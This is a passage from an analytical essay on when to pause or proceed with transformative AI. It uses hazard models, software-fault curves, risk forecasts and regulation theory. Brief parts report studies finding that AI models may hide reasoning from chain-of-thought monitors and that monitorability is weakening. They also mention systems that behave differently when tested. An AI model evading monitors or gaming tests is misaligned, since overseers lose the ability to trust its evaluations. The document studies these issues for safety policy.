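The state hazard, u(F), is the danger of having a system at level F. The step hazard, v(F)F′, is the danger of advancing to a stronger system, and it is proportional to the speed of development, F′. Safety knowledge reduces both hazards in the same proportion. During a pause F′ is zero, so only the state hazard remains.

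Gan sets the two hazards equal throughout full-speed development. Three quarters of the total hazard then falls in the last three months, when capability is rising fastest. A society that hurried to the end of development before pausing would already have faced most of this hazard.

### Early and late pauses

In Gan's model, an early pause [protects more of the later development](#the-condition-that-marks-the-best-date) and adds less danger than a late one. But stronger systems may make safety research more productive, and some early knowledge may go out of date as the systems change.

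Gan compares these forces for a 12-month pause in which the company moves its capability researchers' computing power to safety research, then resumes development at the original pace. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent.

| Productivity of safety research by the end | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best start |
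|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | All | Month 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Triples | All | Month 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Unchanged | Half | Month 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Triples | Half | Month 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

A much later pause becomes best only when both forces favor waiting, and even then it lowers the risk by just 3 more points. One reason is that capability rises slowly at first. By month 9, the company has covered less than a fifth of the distance, so its safety research is only about 22 percent more productive than at the start. By the time research becomes much more productive, most of the danger is close.

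Bostrom and Gan therefore disagree about the best time to pause largely because they assume different things. In Bostrom's scenarios with 5 percent progress in Phase 1, the continuous rate of progress rises about 23-fold when the system becomes ready. Gan allows for at most a threefold increase over all of development. He also includes the danger of building and keeping the system, which Bostrom's main scenarios leave out. The late pause looks better if the productivity gain is very large and the finished system can be safely contained. But if dangerous systems appear during development, a company that waits for the best research conditions may never reach them.

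A pause can help even if the company learns nothing about safety. If its computing power keeps growing during the pause, it can then move faster through the later, more dangerous levels. In this case, a 12-month pause at the start lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, while one that starts after about month 13 raises it. Gan warns that this result depends on the step hazard being proportional to speed. If rapid steps are more dangerous than that, the harm from the fast restart could exceed the benefit of the pause, a possibility Bostrom also lists.

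### Promising both safety and speed

Gan then considers two promises a government could make before it knows how productive safety research is. The first is to keep the hazard below about 4.9 percent a month at all times for three leading companies together, or 1.6 percent each. The second is the [12-month limit](#what-waiting-costs) on how late any stage of development may come.

At full speed, the hazard passes the ceiling in month 13. A pause that begins later breaks the first promise, even if it greatly reduces total risk. A pause that begins too early can also fail if the company does not learn enough to protect the final systems. With a looser ceiling of 15 percent a month and the assumptions in the last row of the table above, only pauses that start between months 13.5 and 15.8 satisfy both promises. The best of these starts in month 13.5, about four months later than the best pause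 without a ceiling.

A plan can keep both promises only if safety research is productive enough. Gan measures productivity relative to the level that fits his main scenario. At that level, the company needs at least 17.2 months of learning at the fastest possible rate to bring the final system under the original ceiling, and with the extra year it has 30 months. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as that, even 30 months is too little.

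Gan finds a plan that works if productivity is at least 69 percent of the fitted level. For the first year, the company stops development and puts all its computing power into safety research. Its computing power quadruples by then, so it can repeat the original 18 months of development with an eighth of the total instead of half. The rest goes to safety research until development ends in month 30. Whether some other plan could work between 57 and 69 percent is an open question.

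At the fitted productivity, this plan leaves a 2 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent for full-speed development. At the lowest productivity the plan can tolerate, its risk rises to 8 percent, and the risk from full-speed development would be even higher than 75 percent.

In exchange for this safety, customers go without service for 30 months. They lose all the value they would have received at full speed over the first two years, but only 13 percent over five years, because computing power grows so quickly that most of the five-year value comes near the end. Gan does not adjust these figures for the chance that a catastrophe would end the services, so they overstate what customers lose on average.

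A government that could rule out any productivity below the fitted level could choose a plan with a much smaller loss. The company would do only safety research for seven and a half months, then give 39 percent of its computing power to customers during development. The loss over five years would be 4.1 percent, though customers would lose about half the value of the first two years. The chance of catastrophe would be 8 percent at the fitted productivity, because this plan has no safety margin. Better evidence about safety research would therefore be valuable even if it did not make the research more productive.

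A strict ceiling can raise the total risk if research turns out to be weak. Gan tests this with a company that slows down just enough to stay under the ceiling, and adjusts the hazards so that full speed still carries a 75 percent risk. At half the fitted research productivity, the ceiling delays some stages of development by 25 months. At a quarter, the delay is 52 months, and the chance of catastrophe is 20 percentage points higher than at full speed because the company spends years just below the ceiling. A rule that fixed the shares of computing power for customers and safety research would keep the delay to 12 months and lower the risk by about 15 percentage points.

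### Where the numbers come from

The main inputs to Gan's scenario, including the 18 months of development and the 75 percent risk, are judgements by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose other inputs himself, such as the equal split between state and step hazard. He also chose to model the group's strict safety rules as a 12-month pause at the start with no growth in computing power, and the fitted productivity depends on that choice.

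Gan also cites much lower estimates of the risk. In 2022 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 25 percent chance of a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and in surveys the median AI researcher's estimate was 5 to 10 percent. Assuming a lower risk at full speed doesn't change the 57 and 69 percent thresholds in his model, because he lowers the ceiling in proportion.

The speed of development has a larger effect on customers. If development takes 36 months at full speed instead of 18, the two thresholds fall to 50 and 59 percent, so it becomes somewhat easier to keep both promises together. But the plan that starts with a year of safety research then leaves customers without service for four years, and they lose 43 percent of the five-year value instead of 13 percent. Slower development also strengthens the case for a later pause if early knowledge goes out of date. If half of that knowledge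 is lost and productivity stays the same, the best time to start the pause moves from month 2 to month 21.

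## Evidence about real curves

Software testers often record each fault as they find it, fit a curve to the record to measure how quickly testing reduces the danger, and use the curve to decide when to release the program. For AI, there are only guesses and forecasts about how quickly preparation reduces the danger.

### Curves fitted to software faults

Let m(t) be the expected number of faults that testers have found after a time t, and a the number they would find if they tested forever. In 1979 Goel and Okumoto assumed that testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number that remain. This gives

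m(t) = a(1 − e<sup>−bt</sup>),

where b is the rate at which testers find the remaining faults. The number left falls exponentially, like the transition risk on the [simplest curve with diminishing returns](#curves-with-diminishing-returns).

Other records start more slowly. According to Saxena, Kumar and colleagues, in *Modeling Software Release Time and Software Patch Release Time*, Yamada, Ohba and Osaki found in 1983 that the number of faults in their data grew along an S-shaped curve. They proposed the delayed S-shaped curve,

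m(t) = a[1 − (1 + bt)e<sup>−bt</sup>].

This curve results if dealing with a fault takes two steps, such as noticing a failure and then tracing its cause, each taking 1/b on average. Few faults get through both steps at the start, so the curve begins flat. It is steepest at time 1/b.

*An NHPP Software Reliability Model with S-Shaped Growth Curve* (2017) fits ten curves to each of three records of software failures. One record covers 25 hours of computer time testing a command-and-control system from Bell Laboratories. The next table shows the number of failures on three of the fitted curves. The last column is the new curve the paper proposes, which has the lowest mean squared error of the ten on this record, with a typical error of about 2.7 failures.

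| Hours of testing | Exponential | Delayed S-shaped | New curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.5 | 6.3 | 28.9 |
| 5 | 67.8 | 66.2 | 70.9 |
| 10 | 101.8 | 108.5 | 97.8 |
| 25 | 131.7 | 124.5 | 138.0 |

The exponential curve fits this record better than the delayed S-shaped curve, which starts too slowly and levels off too soon. The new curve is called S-shaped, but here it rises by 29 failures in the first hour, 15 in the second and 11 in the third, so its returns diminish from the first hour. The paper also fits a curve by Ohba with an adjustable S-shape, which becomes exponential when the adjustment is zero. On all three records, the fitted version is almost identical to the exponential curve.

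These results do not rule out a slow start in other projects. Saxena and colleagues report that Ohba's curve gives more realistic estimates than the exponential one, especially for records in calendar time. At least two of the three records above use computer time. Testers who need several weeks to learn a program and set up their tests will find few faults in those weeks, even if each hour of actual testing has diminishing returns. The timing problem also uses calendar time, so a field that is slow to hire and train researchers could also produce an S-shaped curve.

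### When to release the program

Suppose that fixing a fault costs c₁ before release and a larger amount, c₂, afterwards, and that each week of testing costs c₃. If people use the program until date L, the expected cost of releasing it at date T is

C(T) = c₁m(T) + c₂[m(L) − m(T)] + c₃T.

Another week of testing costs c₃ and finds about m′(T) faults, each of which saves c₂ − c₁. At the best date after today, the two effects are equal:

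m′(T) = c₃/(c₂ − c₁).

The testers should keep testing while the number of faults they find each week exceeds this ratio. Suppose there are 100 faults, b is 0.1 a week and the ratio is 1.11 faults a week. On the exponential curve, the testers find 10 faults a week at first and 1.11 a week by week 22, when they should release the program.

On the delayed S-shaped curve, the rate starts at zero, passes 1.11 faults a week soon after week 1, peaks at 3.7 in week 10 and returns to 1.11 in week 34. The cost therefore rises until about week 1, then falls to its minimum near week 34. The early rise is small enough that within three weeks the testers have saved more than the testing has cost. But the best date still jumps, from week 18 to an immediate release, as the ratio rises past 3 faults a week. On the exponential curve, the best date at that ratio is week 12, and it moves smoothly toward today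 as the ratio rises to 10.

Relying on the fitted curve can also lead to release too early. Nagaraju and Fiondella, in *Online Optimal Release Time for Non-homogeneous Poisson Process Software Reliability Growth Model*, tested the rule on a record of 397 faults. They assumed that fixing a fault costs $100 before release and $15,000 afterward, and that testing costs $20 per unit of time. At those costs, testing is worthwhile if it finds more than one fault every 745 units. They refitted the exponential curve every 500 units, using only the data available by then, and noted when the rule first favored release.

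The curve first recommended release at time 30,500, when the testers had found about 285 faults. Over the next 49,000 units they found about 90 more, or one every 530 units, and finding them saved more than the extra testing cost. Releasing at the first signal would have cost 21 percent more than releasing at the true best date, 79,397. Waiting another 10,000 units would have cut the excess to about 5 percent, and waiting until 51,000 would have cut it to 0.3 percent. Nagaraju and Fiondella therefore suggest waiting until the curve has recommended release several times in a row. These results come from one record, and they assume that the program contained no faults beyond the 397.

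A change in costs can also move the best release date by different amounts on two curves fitted to the same data. For the Bell Laboratories system, *An NHPP Software Reliability Model* calculates the best date when the cost of fixing faults under warranty rises from 200 to 1,000. The date moves from hour 14.3 to hour 16.3 on the delayed S-shaped curve, but from hour 20 to hour 61 on the new curve. The new curve has a long tail, on which the remaining faults eventually decline as a power of time, so further testing is still useful when the delayed S-shaped curve is nearly flat.

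### From faults to catastrophes

Software companies can correct their mistakes. Saxena and colleagues describe companies that release a program early to gain market share and patch it later. Each fault that reaches customers does limited damage, and the damage adds up, so twice as many faults do roughly twice as much harm. In a transition that a society can attempt only once, however, a single fault might ruin everything.

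The release rule still has a counterpart if each remaining fault has the same small chance, q, of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance of success is then

S(t) = e<sup>−q[a − m(t)]</sup>,

so S′/S equals qm′(t). If life before the transition has no value, the condition for the best date becomes

m′(t) = δ/q.

With a q of 0.9 percent and a waiting cost rate δ of 1 percent a year, the ratio is again 1.11, so the earlier results apply with years in place of weeks. A society with 100 faults has a 41 percent chance of success if it goes ahead today. Its best date is year 22 on the exponential curve, which gives the plan a value of 0.73, or year 34 on the delayed S-shaped curve, which gives it a value of 0.62. The early trap remains on the S-shaped curve, because an S-shaped record of faults gives a success curve that is not log-concave.

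To apply this rule, a society would have to know which faults are dangerous and roughly how many remain. Software testers learn this from repeated failures. AI researchers can count the faults they find but not the catastrophes those faults would have caused. If the easiest faults to find are also the least dangerous, the number of new faults found could fall quickly while the transition risk hardly changed.

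### Guesses about AI safety research

Gan acknowledges that no one has a comparable record for AI safety research. McAleese guessed in 2022 that a superintelligence built that year would have a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each year of research would lower the risk by about 1 percentage point. At this constant rate, research would take about 50 years to eliminate the risk.

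He concluded that AI development should speed up only if a year without superintelligence added more than about 1 percent of existential risk from other sources. This threshold is too low for the early years, because waiting endangers only the society's chance of success, which starts at 50 percent. The correct threshold is therefore 2 percent a year at first and falls to 1 percent as success becomes nearly certain.

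A reviewer doubted that risk would fall in a straight line, writing that it would be very surprising if lowering it from 50 to 49 percent took about as long as lowering it from 2 to 1 percent, unless the number of researchers grew exponentially. If each year's work removes a constant fraction of the remaining risk, the second reduction takes 34 times as long as the first. McAleese, who had relied partly on growth in the field to offset diminishing returns, admitted that he might have underestimated how strongly returns diminish.

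Suppose each researcher removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. To keep the risk falling by 1 percentage point a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 2 percent a year when the risk is 50 percent, 10 percent a year when it is 10 percent, and 50 percent a year when it is 2 percent. By the time the risk had fallen from 50 percent to 1 percent, the field would be 50 times as large. Better tools or more relevant research could replace some of this growth, but the risk seems unlikely to fall in a straight line all the way to zero.

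Accepting the objection can shorten or lengthen the best wait. Suppose the risk starts at 50 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 2 percent a year, so that the first year still removes about 1 percentage point. The best wait is then 20 years if δ is 1 percent and about 118 years if δ is 0.1 percent, compared with 50 years on the straight line in both cases. The wait can exceed 50 years because some risk always remains to be removed.

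In 2015, *Differential technological development*, by the charity evaluator GiveWell, calculated how steep the curve would have to be to justify delay, without guessing its actual shape. It used a survey from a 2008 conference on global catastrophic risk. The median participant gave a 19 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from advanced AI. GiveWell spread the other 14 points evenly over the 85 years from 2015 and assumed that safe AI would end those risks.

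Getting advanced AI one year sooner would then remove about 0.16 percentage points of other risk. This would make humanity safer overall unless losing a year of preparation raised AI risk by more than 3.29 percent in relative terms, from 5 percent to about 5.16 percent. If AI risk were instead ten times as large as all the other risks combined, the relative increase needed to break even would be only 0.12 percent.

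GiveWell gives the example of someone who thinks that 20 more years of research would halve the risk from AI, from 5 to 2.5 percent. Research would then remove an average of 0.125 percentage points a year, while other dangers add 0.16, so the average year of delay would increase the total risk. GiveWell notes that uneven progress would complicate this. If research removes a constant fraction of the remaining AI risk each year, it removes 0.17 points in the first year and 0.09 in the twentieth. The best delay is then about three years, even though a 20-year delay would be worse than none.

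GiveWell had little confidence in the survey's estimates. The 5 percent figure also presumably depends on the participants' assumptions about when AI would arrive and how much preparation would come first, so it isn't an estimate of the risk of a transition in 2015.

### Forecasts for different arrival dates

Some forecasters have estimated how the risk depends on when artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts from the public, asked this in *How does the level of existential risk posed by AGI depend on its arrival time?* (2022). The next table compares the forecasts it collected with those of one participant in *Forecasting thread*, an online discussion from the same year.

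| AGI arrives | Risk, Metaculus | Risk, one forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | 50% | 65% |
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 60% |
| 2030s | 28% | 55% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | 50% |
| 2060 or later | 15% | 45% |

After 2030, both sets of forecasts show diminishing returns. From the middle of the 2025–2029 period, the Metaculus figures closely follow an exponential curve with a [floor](#curves-that-level-off-above-zero-risk) of 15 percent and a continuous rate of progress of about 15 percent a year. If life before the transition has no value, the best wait on that curve is 7 years when δ is 2.5 percent, 13 years when it is 1 percent and 28 years when it is 0.1 percent.

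The single forecaster's curve is much flatter. Between the late 2020s and the mid-2030s, the chance of success rises from 40 to 45 percent, a proportional gain of about 1.6 percent a year. The gain then falls to about 0.7 percent a year until mid-century. With a δ of 2.5 percent, this forecaster should want no delay. With a δ of 1 percent, the best date is in the 2030s.

One current proposal, which Axios' *First look* (2026) covered in July, would use an international agreement to spread the development of superintelligence over perhaps a decade instead of a single year. If nine more years had the effect these forecasts suggest, they would lower the risk by about 25 percentage points on the Metaculus curve but only about 5 on the other curve.

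But the forecasts may not show the effect of a deliberate delay, because the date when AGI arrives is also evidence about what kind of technology it is. Suppose AGI is either easy to build, arriving soon with a 50 percent risk, or hard to build, arriving late with a 15 percent risk. The forecast risk would then fall from 50 to 15 percent with later dates, even if preparation achieved nothing. A society that postponed the easy kind would still face a 50 percent risk. Forethought's *Are Short AI Timelines Really Higher-Leverage?* treats the higher risk of AI takeover under short timelines as important, but this comparison is also between possible worlds and does not show what a pause would do in one of them.

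To estimate the curve in the timing problem, forecasters would have to say how the risk from one technology would change if people postponed it by one, five or twenty years. They would also need to know what would happen during the delay, since freezing AI development could have very different effects from delaying the launch of systems that kept improving.

### Whether waiting lowers the risk at all

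If AI systems keep getting more capable while a society waits, it will eventually launch a more powerful system than it could today. Suppose the added capability raises the transition's total hazard at a rate of g a year, while safety research lowers it at a rate of r. The hazard then falls only if r is greater than g. If g is greater, every year of preparation leaves the society worse off, even though its researchers are making progress.

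More capable systems could also be safer in some ways. McAleese suggests that they may understand instructions better and behave more reliably. But in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported for the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI system's misbehavior are weakening, some faster than expected (*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*).

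An OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), suggests the same. It examined how well models can reason without writing their thoughts down and how well they can control what their written reasoning shows. Better basic training improves the first ability, and later stages of training can increase the second. The researchers expect models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they become more intelligent, although they call their measures of both abilities imperfect.

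Neither study measures the transition risk, which could still fall if other safety methods improve faster than monitoring gets worse. Both are also about changes in the models, so their results are a stronger argument against letting capabilities grow during a delay than against delay itself.

If capabilities eventually stop growing, the risk can rise before it falls. Suppose the transition risk is 50 percent today. Safety research lowers the total hazard at 10 percent a year, while growing capabilities raise it at 15 percent a year for ten years and then stop growing. The risk climbs to 68 percent by year ten. With a δ of 1 percent, a delay of less than 18 years is worse than none, and the best date is year 34, when the plan is worth 0.64. If the society could stop the growth in capabilities today, the risk would fall from the start, and the best date would be year 19, when the plan would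 be worth 0.75.

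## Choosing a date when the curve is uncertain

A society may not know how quickly preparation lowers the risk. If it must fix the date in advance and will learn nothing in the meantime, it should average the chance of success at each date over all the possible curves, weighting each by its probability. The condition S′/S = δ then applies to the average curve. In the examples below, life before the transition has no value unless stated otherwise.

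### Averaging the curves

Uncertainty about the starting risk alone does not change the best fixed date. Suppose the risk today is equally likely to be 10 or 90 percent and falls at a continuous rate of 10 percent a year in either case. The average risk starts at 50 percent and falls at the same rate, so with a δ of 1 percent the best date is year 17, as it would be if today's risk were known to be 50 percent.

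Uncertainty about the speed of progress does change the shape. Suppose the risk is 50 percent today, and preparation is equally likely to reduce it at a continuous rate of 20 percent a year or not at all. The average risk is then

p(t) = 0.25 + 0.25e<sup>−0.2t</sup>.

This curve has a [floor](#curves-that-level-off-above-zero-risk) of 25 percent, although neither possible curve levels off there. With a δ of 1 percent, the best date is about year 10. It would be year 12 if preparation were certain to work, and today if it were certain not to. The best date is much closer to year 12 than to today because going too early when preparation works does more damage than waiting when it doesn't.

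Averaging the speeds instead of the curves would be a mistake. The average speed is 10 percent a year, which would again give a best date of year 17. That is seven years too late, and it lowers the plan's value from 0.65 to 0.63. The society would also overestimate that value as 0.77, which is what the plan would be worth if the speed were a steady 10 percent a year.

When the speed of progress is uncertain, the average risk falls by a smaller percentage each year. The risk soon disappears where progress is fast, so a growing share of the remaining average comes from the possibilities where progress is slow. Suppose the speed averages 10 percent a year and follows an exponential distribution, in which low speeds are likelier than high ones. The average curve is then exactly the [power-law curve](#curves-with-diminishing-returns) p(0) × 10/(10 + t). Compared with a steady 10 percent a year,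 the best wait is slightly shorter when a year's delay loses a lot, and much longer when it loses little.

Uncertainty about the background hazard also favors a longer wait. If the hazard is equally likely to be 0.2 or 1.8 percent a year, a society's initial estimate is the average, 1 percent. Surviving for fifty years gives it some evidence that the lower figure is right, and its estimate falls to about 0.7 percent. The effect on the best date is often small. For a transition risk that starts at 50 percent and falls at 10 percent a year, this uncertainty moves the best date only from year 17 to year 18.

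### An average with two good dates

Averaging can also produce two local optima from curves that have only one each. Suppose the chance of success follows a [logistic curve](#s-shaped-curves) with a steepness, k, of 1, but its midpoint is equally likely to be year 5 or year 40. If the society knew the midpoint, then with a δ of 1 percent the best date would be about year 10 for the earlier midpoint and about year 45 for the later one. The average chance of success rises to 50 percent, stays there for about 25 years and then rises to nearly 100 percent.

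| Date of attempt | Average chance of success | Value at a δ of 1% | Value at a δ of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 10 | 50% | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| Year 25 | 50% | 0.39 | 0.24 |
| Year 35 | 50% | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Year 44 | 99% | 0.64 | 0.26 |

At a δ of 1 percent, the local optima are near years 10 and 44, and the later one is better. At 3 percent, the earlier one is better and moves to about year 8. The best date jumps from the later optimum to the earlier one at a δ of about 2 percent.

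Planning for the average midpoint, between years 22 and 23, would be a bad compromise. At a δ of 1 percent, the society would make the attempt in year 27. That is 17 years later than necessary if the problem is easy, and the attempt would almost certainly fail if the problem is hard.

The two optima appear because the possible midpoints are so far apart. If the society's probabilities for the midpoint instead formed a single bell-shaped curve, however wide, the average success curve would still be log-concave and there would be one best date. Someone who expects a problem to take either five years or forty therefore needs to be more careful in choosing a date than someone who expects it to take somewhere between five and forty.

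### Rules instead of dates

If evidence will arrive during the wait, the society should choose a rule for what to do after each possible result. Suppose that, in the last example, it can tell by year 10 whether the problem was easy. If the problem was easy, the society should make the transition then. Otherwise, it should wait until about year 45. At a δ of 1 percent, this rule is worth 0.77, compared with 0.64 for the best fixed date. At 3 percent, a similar rule is worth 0.51 instead of 0.38.

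Evidence can matter even if it leaves the average risk estimate unchanged. A society that learns today whether its risk is 10 or 90 percent should wait about one year if it is 10 percent and about 23 years if it is 90 percent. Learning this before choosing a date raises the average value of its plan from 0.77 to 0.81.

Evidence can also justify a transition that wouldn't be worth attempting on any fixed date. For the society whose preparation may not work, the average chance of success never exceeds 75 percent. If its break-even success probability κ is 80 percent, it should therefore never commit to a fixed date. But if it can see whether preparation is working, it should go in about year 20 if preparation is working and never go otherwise.

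Real evidence contains errors. In the earlier example of a [breakthrough that arrives at random](#sudden-steps-and-breakthroughs), the best plan was worth 0.64 if the society recognized the breakthrough at once and 0.54 if it could not recognize it. If a test takes an average of two years to notice the breakthrough, waiting is worth 0.62. If the test takes an average of ten years, waiting is slightly worse than choosing a date without a test.

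False alarms similarly reduce the test's value. Suppose the test detects the breakthrough immediately, but until then gives false alarms at a rate of 5 percent a year, the same as the breakthrough's arrival rate. If the society goes ahead at the first report, its plan is worth 0.58. If false alarms are four times as frequent, the plan is worth 0.54, and the test loses nearly all its value.

### Bostrom's testing model

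In Bostrom's model of superintelligence, safety work is fastest just after the system is [ready to deploy](#preparation-that-speeds-up-near-the-transition) and then slows down. He adds safety tests to this model and assumes that the society does not know how dangerous the system is. The system's starting risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50 percent. Bostrom describes these as the risks when the system becomes ready, but his results fit only if work in Phase 1, before that point, has already reduced them.

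Safety work then reduces the risk by the same proportion whichever starting value is correct. Bostrom assumes that better safety methods also make better tests possible, so researchers run a new test each time this work has cut the risk by another 20 percent. If there was no Phase 1 and progress later slows to 5 percent a year, the first three cuts are complete after about two months, seven months and 20 months, and the fourth in year six.

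A system fails a test with a probability equal to its current risk. The society then uses Bayes' rule to update its beliefs about the starting risk. It multiplies the probability of each possible starting risk by the chance that a system with that starting risk would have produced the observed result, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

Suppose there was no Phase 1. By the two-month test, the average risk has fallen from 50 to 40 percent. The society then lowers its estimate to 24 percent if the system passes or raises it to 64 percent if it fails. Five months later, after another test and more safety work, the estimate is 13 percent if the system passed both tests and 56 percent if it failed both. Without tests, it would be 32 percent.

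At each moment, the society chooses between launching now and waiting for more safety work and possibly another test. Bostrom finds the best choice by working backward from a distant final date in steps of 0.05 years (about 18 days). At each step, he compares the value of launching with the average value of waiting, for every combination of beliefs the society might hold.

The next table shows the average pause after the system becomes ready, with one column for each of five of the seven starting risks. The society does not know which starting risk it faces.

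| Phase 1 | Later slow progress | 1% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% a year | 1.4 years | 2.7 years | 4.9 years | 7.3 years | 8.9 years |
| None | 10% a year | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 4.8 years | 5.8 years | 6.1 years |
| 5 years at 5% | 5% a year | 1.1 years | 1.7 years | 3.1 years | 4.7 years | 5.5 years |
| 10 years at 5% | 5% a year | 5 months | 11 months | 1.8 years | 3.1 years | 3.9 years |
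| 20 years at 5% | 5% a year | 4 months | 9 months | 1.1 years | 1.3 years | 1.3 years |

The society delays dangerous systems longer because they tend to fail. It usually delays even the safest system for a while, because it needs time to find out that the system is safe. In Bostrom's earlier results, launching that system at once is best if everyone knows that its risk is 1 percent.

Bostrom then compares testing with the best fixed pause for a society that has the same initial beliefs but no tests. "Gain" is the increase in expected utility, which he uses to measure the plan's value.

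| Phase 1 | Later slow progress | Fixed pause | Average pause with tests | Risk, fixed pause | Risk with tests | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 3.90 years | 5.05 years | 22.9% | 20.6% | 3.58% |
| None | 10% | 6.30 years | 4.23 years | 15.4% | 16.9% | 2.95% |
| 5 years at 5% | 5% | 1.30 years | 3.23 years | 20.2% | 17.3% | 1.31% |
| 5 years at 10% | 10% | 1.50 years | 3.03 years | 15.1% | 11.5% | 1.71% |
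| 10 years at 5% | 5% | 1.30 years | 2.05 years | 15.7% | 14.8% | 0.37% |
| 10 years at 10% | 10% | 1.30 years | 1.09 years | 9.1% | 9.1% | 0.45% |
| 20 years at 5% | 5% | 1.30 years | 0.93 years | 9.4% | 9.6% | 0.28% |
| 20 years at 10% | 10% | 0.30 years | 0.25 years | 4.2% | 4.2% | 0.06% |

In the second row, testing raises the average risk at launch but still improves the plan. The most dangerous systems wait about as long as they would under the fixed pause, while the safest ones launch more than four years earlier. After a long Phase 1, the best pause is short, so test results rarely change the decision much.

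The fixed pauses in this table are doubtful. With no tests, uncertainty about the starting risk should not affect the best pause, so by Bostrom's formulas each pause should match his earlier result for a known risk of 50 percent. The first two rows list pauses of 3.9 and 6.3 years, but the earlier results are 1.3 and 4.1 years, and three other rows also have longer pauses than before. Bostrom may have used different settings for the testing model. If he used the same ones, a pause of 1.3 years in the first row is about 1.2 percent better than one of 3.9 years, so roughly a third of the reported gain comes from comparing the tests with a fixed pause that is too long. Compared with the earlier pauses, testing also no longer shortens the average wait by more than a few weeks in any row.

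### What tests need in order to help

Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to how rare and insensitive his tests are. They can separate terrible systems from ones that are not obviously terrible, but they usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent risk. A system with a 10 percent risk is only 1.125 times as likely to pass a test as one with a 20 percent risk, so it takes about six passes in a row to double the odds in favor of the lower figure. He adds that researchers could also learn from real tests what to fix, which his model leaves out.

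The model treats each test result as an independent draw that depends only on the system's current risk. It leaves out systems that behave differently when tested and flaws that every test misses. If many tests miss the same flaw, a long series of passes is much weaker evidence of safety than Bostrom's calculation implies.

Decision-makers must also be willing and able to act on the test results, which Bostrom calls crucial. If a company will launch on a planned date whatever the results, the tests cannot improve its choice of date. Ignoring only the failures is also dangerous. Suppose a company with no Phase 1 repeats the tests and launches after the first pass. A system with a starting risk of 80 percent has an 87 percent chance of passing at least one of the tests at 2, 7 and 20 months. Under Bostrom's rule, earlier failures still count after a pass.

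### Rules for the worst case

Everything so far has required probabilities for the different curves. A society that distrusts its probabilities can instead choose the plan with the best worst-case result. It can also choose the plan with the smallest maximum regret, where regret is how much worse a plan does than the best plan for the curve that turns out to be correct.

The three approaches give different dates if δ is 1 percent and preparation may either reduce a 50 percent risk at 20 percent a year or do nothing.

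| Aim | Date | Value if preparation works | Value if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best average value | Year 10 | 0.84 | 0.45 |
| Best worst case | Today | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Smallest maximum regret | Year 7 | 0.81 | 0.47 |

Under the worst-case rule, the society goes today, because the worst possibility is that waiting achieves nothing. This avoids a small loss if preparation fails but gives up a large benefit if it works. In the example where the starting risk is either 10 or 90 percent, the society waits 23 years under the same rule, because the worst possibility is then a high risk that preparation can reduce. A worst-case rule therefore doesn't always lead to a later date, and the date depends heavily on which possibilities the society includes.

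*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) applies the regret approach to a government that must fix rules for AI companies' computing power before it knows how well safety research works. It considers a baseline, nine cases that each change one assumption, and three that combine unfavorable changes. A rule's regret in each case is its chance of catastrophe minus that of the best available rule for that case, in percentage points. Gan asks for a guarantee that holds at every level of research productivity the government cannot rule out, which is a stricter standard.

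A government may be even less certain about what a company will learn than about the technology itself. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) studies a firm that can expand a technology but never reverse the expansion. The technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the firm learns about it by using it on a larger scale and by waiting. The firm may learn things the regulator does not. It also has too much reason to expand, because it bears less than the full harm or receives more than its share of the benefits.

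They recommend an adaptive speed limit, which caps the scale of the technology at each date. The cap follows the path of expansion the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology and had only its own information. The firm can choose any scale below the cap without paying a tax. As the regulator learns more, it revises the cap on future expansion.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that no rule has a better worst case than the speed limit, across everything the firm might learn and all the preferences they allow it to have. The firm might learn nothing beyond what the regulator knows. The regulator then cannot do better than its own best path, so no rule can guarantee more than the value of that path. The speed limit guarantees that value because a firm that goes slower than the limit must have learned of a danger or expect to learn something useful, and a firm this eager to expand holds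 back only when doing so also benefits society.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, had already shown why a tax can be much worse than a hard cap. Suppose a firm pays a constant tax on each unit of development and watches for signs of disaster. As long as nothing goes wrong, it may become just optimistic enough to continue when a regulator with the same beliefs would want to stop. Under the worst pattern of learning, the harm to society has no upper limit. A hard cap stops the firm however optimistic it has become.

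The 2026 result also shows that, if the technology has a finite number of possible levels, then of the rules with this guarantee, only the adaptive speed limit would never give the regulator a reason to replace it later. A fixed date lacks this advantage, because people may want to change it as soon as they learn something new.

A one-off transition has only two levels, before and after, so the speed limit becomes an earliest permitted date. That date moves as the regulator's evidence changes, and the company may choose to go later. Koh and Sanguanmoo also extend their result to preparation by assuming that a harmful technology becomes beneficial at some rate while people work on it. If that rate is constant before the transition, the risk falls exponentially, as it does on the simplest curve with diminishing returns.

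The guarantee's worst case covers only what the firm might know and want, so the regulator must still choose the path using its own probabilistic beliefs about the technology. If the regulator is too optimistic about preparation, its earliest permitted date may be wrong. The result also assumes that the firm is at least as eager as society to go ahead, because a speed limit cannot stop an overly cautious firm from waiting too long.

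Waiting can also prevent some kinds of learning. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge in hindsight that the pause on large AI experiments proposed in a 2023 open letter would have been premature, because more powerful systems had not caused significant harm and people had learned a great deal by building them. Bostrom's tests, by contrast, come from safety work on a system that has been built but not launched. How much a society can learn before the transition therefore depends on whether it can study the dangerous technology without using it on a large scale.
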